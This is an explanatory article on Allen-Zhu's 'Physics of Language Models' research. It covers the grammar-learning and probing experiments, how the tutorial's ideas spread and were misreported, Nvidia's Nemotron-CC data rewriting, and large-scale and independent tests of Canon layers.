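The work on language structure, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 1, uses context-free grammars. These are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with others, and a rule applies whatever stands next to the symbol. Three rules are enough to generate every properly matched string of round brackets:

- S →
- S → ( S )
- S → S S

Starting from S, the second rule gives (S), the third turns this into (SS), and using the first rule twice gives (()()). The parse is the record of which rule produced which part.

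Brackets are too easy a test, because a "(" directly followed by ")" always forms a pair. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted grammars in which a short stretch of text could have come from several different rules, so that a model would need the wider context to tell which one. Their hardest grammar has seven levels of symbols and produces strings of a few hundred digits, all 1, 2 or 3. Ordinary English is much less demanding in this respect, and a model with about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar based on English sentences.

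The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem, stores the results and combines them. In (()()), characters 2 and 3 form an S, and so do characters 4 and 5. Characters 2 to 5 then form an S by the third rule, and the whole string forms an S by the second.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained 86-million-parameter models on strings alone, without showing them the rules or the parses. Given the first 50 characters of a new string, the models could usually complete it correctly, which random guessing would almost never do. A linear probe recovered the parse from the models' internal states. On the hardest grammar, the probe identified which higher-level symbol each character belonged to with 93% to 100% accuracy, depending on the level, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained network. The models stored the information about a completed part at or next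 to its last character.

The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one. At the end of one part of a string, the models paid extra attention to the end of the neighboring part. In the bracket example, a model would look back from character 5 to character 3, where dynamic programming would fetch the stored result. Allen-Zhu and Li call this strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, but they admit that identifying a specific version of the algorithm is nearly impossible because it has so many.

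Another experiment complicates this account. The original GPT-2 labels each token with its absolute position in the text, such as 57th. Newer designs use the distance between tokens, either directly or through a method called rotary encoding. On the hardest grammar, the original design's next-character probabilities were about eight to ten times further from the true ones than the newer designs' were, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. It also did worse than a model with "uniform" attention, which gives equal weight to a fixed number of preceding tokens whatever they contain. The 2025 journal version of the paper says this surprising result inspired Canon layers, small components that mix each token's internal state with those of the few tokens before it.

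The model with uniform attention cannot direct its attention to the ends of neighboring parts, because its attention doesn't depend on the text. Yet the probe recovered the parse from its internal states just as accurately. So standard models may learn these grammars through the attention pattern that resembles dynamic programming, but a model can learn much of the structure without it. The advantage of uniform attention over the original design is specific to this setting. Allen-Zhu and Li report that uniform attention does much worse on real text.

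Errors in the training data helped here too. The researchers randomly replaced about 15% of the characters at the start of a string and asked for a valid continuation. Models trained only on correct strings succeeded about 30% of the time. When a tenth of the training strings contained errors, models succeeded 60% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. These models had learned to continue correct text correctly and faulty text with more errors, so the improvement appeared only when the researchers made them choose the most likely next characters instead of sampling more freely.

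According to Chen, Allen-Zhu presented the grammar results at the tutorial as evidence that language models can plan, on the grounds that dynamic programming is a basic form of planning. That is open to dispute, because parsing organizes text that already exists. To continue a string, the model also has to work out which characters may come next, but it can do this one character at a time without deciding how the string will end. The arithmetic results are stronger evidence of planning, because which steps are worth taking depends on the question. Even there, each problem has only one set of needed quantities, so the model never has to choose the best of several routes to the answer.

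## How did the tutorial's ideas spread, and do they hold for large models?

A recording of the Vienna talk was soon available on YouTube, with a link to the project page in its description. One attendee wrote about the tutorial on a Telegram channel during the conference and posted the recording there when it came out. A Korean blogger put it at the top of a reading list, followed by three of the papers. Sengupta and Chakraborty used the material in a course on large language models at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Their slides link to the recording and to separate online talks about each part.

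Chen and Ericsson each wrote a summary of the tutorial. Chen's presents it as help with two expensive problems for companies: finding good training data and evaluating a finished model. Ericsson's September 2024 post covers the reasoning and knowledge papers but skips the one on grammar.

It is hard to tell how much of this interest came from the tutorial. The knowledge papers were already public, and Li's Harvard seminar had covered their results nine months earlier. The talk, the papers and the separate videos share a title and much of their content, so someone who mentions "Physics of Language Models" could mean any of them.

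The vocabulary appeared again in February 2025 at the AAAI conference in Philadelphia, where *The Quest for A Science of Language Models* (Han and Ji, 2025) divided research on language models into "ethology", "physiology" and "physics". The slides that introduce this scheme don't credit Allen-Zhu, and they use the words differently. Han and Ji's "physics" covers laws that hold across many models, such as how performance grows with size, and results about what models cannot do. They put syntax, knowledge and reasoning under ethology, the three subjects Allen-Zhu wanted to move from ethology to physics. Han and Ji may have borrowed his terms and redefined them, or arrived at a similar analogy independently.

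### What changed in the retelling

The paper used 100,000 invented biographies, not ten, as Chen writes. Most readers could guess that ten are too few to train a model, but Chen's other mistake is harder to notice. The researchers pretrained the model on all the biographies and held back only the questions about half of the people. Chen writes that Allen-Zhu pretrained it on half of the biographies and tested it on the people in the other half. The model's failure would then be no surprise, because it would never have seen the answers. Ericsson describes this part correctly.

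Chen also wrongly says that each fact appeared only once in the experiment. The model was trained on each biography many times, which is why its failure is interesting.

Ericsson writes that a birth date contains 60.21 bits of information, but the formula beside that figure comes to about 16. His figure is higher than the 47.6 bits in a person's whole biography. He also writes that GPT-4 failed the birth-date tests "at least as of July 2024", although the scores he quotes come from tests in 2023. This mistake matters more than the arithmetic one because it makes old results look current.

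### Did companies use the advice?

Allen-Zhu says that many people have found the results useful, and asks them to acknowledge it. His most specific example is Nemotron-CC, a pretraining dataset that Nvidia made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language model produced 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens by rewriting web pages. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu calls this rewriting an application of knowledge augmentation.

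In Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Su, Kong and colleagues say they took the main idea from *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues. The body of the Nvidia paper does not mention Allen-Zhu, though it cites his co-author Li for other work on synthetic data. Maini and colleagues had trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that adding rephrased text worked better than doubling the amount of real text. Their paper came out in January 2024, about four months after Allen-Zhu and Li's first knowledge paper, but that doesn't show that Nvidia got the idea from Allen-Zhu and Li, even indirectly.

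Nvidia also rewrote pages to clean up bad writing and to get more text, because training on the same page more than about four times brings diminishing returns. Still, the result looks much like what the tutorial recommended. A model with 12 billion parameters turned good web pages into short summaries, lists of facts and about 500 billion tokens of questions and answers, all for pretraining.

Nvidia's experiments give some idea of how much rewriting helps on real data. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model's training data repeated the best pages eight times, while another's repeated them four times and added rewritten text. The rewritten text raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 55.8 to 56.7. In another comparison, rewriting the worst pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered the MMLU score by about a point. The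 researchers suspect that the rewriting introduced some false information, but they did not check the rewritten text for accuracy.

These gains are much smaller than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% in the biography experiment. In that experiment, the model had initially seen each fact in only one wording, whereas most well-known facts already appear on the web in many wordings. The benchmarks also don't test rare facts separately, and the tutorial's advice should matter most for those. Allen-Zhu cites a larger difference for models trained on Nemotron-CC, which scored 3 and 7 points higher than models trained on two rival datasets. But Nvidia also selected its web pages differently, so the difference can't all be due to rewriting.

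### The problem of small models

In the ICML abstract, Allen-Zhu aimed for laws that would hold for every language model, but his evidence came mostly from models of around 100 million parameters trained on artificial text. The main objection is that such findings may not transfer to large models trained on real text. A large model may learn to do things that a small one can't. Real text also mixes many skills and subjects, and a model may learn differently from it than from millions of arithmetic problems.

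Allen-Zhu answers in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, that ordinary experiments on real text have a worse problem. Academic researchers often compare designs by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Models trained at this scale fail even simple two-step questions, so the comparison cannot show which design is better at reasoning. With artificial data, researchers can train models extensively on one skill, and differences between designs then appear in much smaller models.

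He built five artificial tasks for this purpose. In one, the model gets a list of links between items and must name the item several links after a given one, without writing out the steps. The others test whether a model can follow many dependencies at once, how many facts it can store, whether it can calculate with stored facts, and how well it learns a grammar. The storage test again uses invented biographies, each appearing 100 times.

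### Canon layers

These tasks led Allen-Zhu to Canon layers, which he named after the musical form in which a melody returns after a delay. A Canon layer takes each number in a token's internal state, *h*ₜ, and adds a weighted mix of that number and the corresponding numbers for the three tokens before it:

*h*ₜ + *w*₀*h*ₜ + *w*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃*h*ₜ₋₃

The model learns the four weights in training. *Paper Summary #16* (2026), a guide to the paper, gives an example with values of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 at four successive tokens and weights of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10. The weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.60. Adding this to the current token's value of 1.00 gives 1.60.

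This helps because models often need information about what came just before a token. Suppose a text mentions "Anya Forger" and "Anya" appears again later. To predict "Forger", the model needs a record at the earlier "Forger" that the previous word was "Anya". Transformers such as GPT-2 and LLaMA have to use attention, which can search the whole text, to get this information from one word away. A Canon layer passes it along directly.

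In the artificial tasks, Canon layers at least doubled the number of links a Transformer could follow and recovered some of the storage capacity that gated layers lose. But when Allen-Zhu trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text, the benefit for ordinary Transformers was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Either Canon layers helped only with artificial tasks, or the test on real text was not sensitive enough to detect the benefit.

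### The larger test

To find out, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC. Each of the largest runs cost roughly $100,000. He did the work at Meta, put the results online by December 2025 and presented them in a talk in January 2026. The paper, Part 4.2, is dated December 2025, but he finished writing it later, under the byline "Allen-Zhu Research".

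Sixteen of the runs compared Meta's Llama design with and without Canon layers:

| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU without Canon | MMLU with Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 44.5% | 47.0% | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 45.5% | 46.8% | 37% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 53.2% | 56.1% | 32% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 60.6% | 62.4% | 28% |

The last column shows how much sooner the model with Canon layers reached the final MMLU score of the model without them. Allen-Zhu rounds the figure for the largest models to 30%. In all four settings, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. The models with Canon layers also used a reduced form of rotary encoding, so the results reflect the combined effect of both changes.

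The extra layers take time to compute, so using 30% fewer tokens saves less than 30% of the training time. With the first version of the code, each training step took about 13% longer, which reduced the time saving to about 20%. Allen-Zhu has since cut the slowdown to about 3% or less.

He also reports that his 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size after about a fifteenth of the training. On the ten benchmarks he used for the comparison, his model scored about 63.6 with Canon layers and about 62.6 without them, while Meta's scored 63.2. Canon layers therefore account for little of the reduction in training, most of which must have come from better data and careful tuning.

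The other 48 runs used linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory so that long texts take less computation to process. Results on the artificial tasks had suggested that the simplest of these models, with Canon layers added, would do as well as a more elaborate one, Gated DeltaNet. This prediction held in the large runs. Gated DeltaNet led by up to 1.1 points on the average of 13 benchmarks without Canon layers, but the two models were within 0.3 points of each other with them.

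Results on the artificial tasks also predicted a weakness in linear models that the standard benchmarks don't detect. Allen-Zhu gave each model the birth years of five people and asked for one of the years. Every model could do this when the sentences stood alone. When he mixed in 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, no linear model got more than about 73% right, while the largest Transformers stayed above 97%.

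### A question that almost every model failed

Allen-Zhu then made the question slightly harder. Suppose a text says that Ann was born in 1962, Ben in 1987 and Carl in 2004, and that Dora was born in the same year as Ben. It pairs two more people with Ann and Carl in the same way. To answer when Dora was born, the model has to get from Dora to Ben and then from Ben to 1987. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

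Almost all the models scored within 5 points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

He concludes that developers should include simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, well before the first trillion tokens, instead of saving them for later stages. The large runs all used the same data, so they don't test the effect of adding such examples early. The evidence for his advice comes from the earlier experiments with small models, including the one on retry data.

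The result also limits how well the large runs can test predictions from the artificial tasks. Those tasks predict that Transformers learn to reason over several steps faster than linear models do. Real training could not confirm this, because nearly every model did about as well as guessing. Allen-Zhu takes this as a sign that real training is too insensitive a test. That was true for Canon layers, whose benefit became clear once he used more and better data, but reasoning over several steps has not yet had similar confirmation. If every failure to find a difference is blamed on real training, the artificial tasks' predictions can't be disproved.

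### How strong is the evidence?

The larger test is a serious answer to the objection, at least for model design. Allen-Zhu published the first version of Part 4.1 in May 2025 and released the large Transformers in July, so he published his prediction about them before the results. It is less clear that he predicted the comparison with Gated DeltaNet in advance, since he added it to the paper in a later version.

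But he was testing his own idea, and he trained each model with two or three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the parameters, instead of repeating runs with different random starting values. His code and results are public, and Hugging Face hosts some of the trained models, so others can check the scores without retraining the models.

The large runs also provide almost no evidence about the tutorial's claims on stored facts. They did not measure how many bits a parameter can hold, or test whether a model can retrieve a fact it has seen in only one wording or look up a name from a birth date. It is encouraging for the method that it predicted which design works better, but each of those claims needs its own test in large models.

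Independent tests of Canon layers have been much smaller, with mixed results. Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments* used models of 4 million parameters trained on simple stories. Putting Canon layers in all four recommended places lowered the prediction error from 1.301 to 1.226, but training processed 22% fewer tokens per second. Putting them only inside the attention layer gave a slightly lower error of 1.215. Allen-Zhu had found that the benefits of the four places add up, which may not be true of models this small.

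Canon layers did worse in a contest that allowed only ten minutes of training. According to *Negative Results & Insights* (2026), a contestant's report, the layers made each step take 48% longer, so the model completed a third fewer steps and finished with a higher error than the version without them. Canon layers can still save tokens, but slow code can outweigh that saving when training time is limited.

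Allen-Zhu says that two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have since used components similar to Canon layers. He does not say that their developers got the idea from him. He acknowledges that earlier designs also mixed neighboring tokens in this way, so the developers could have found the idea elsewhere.
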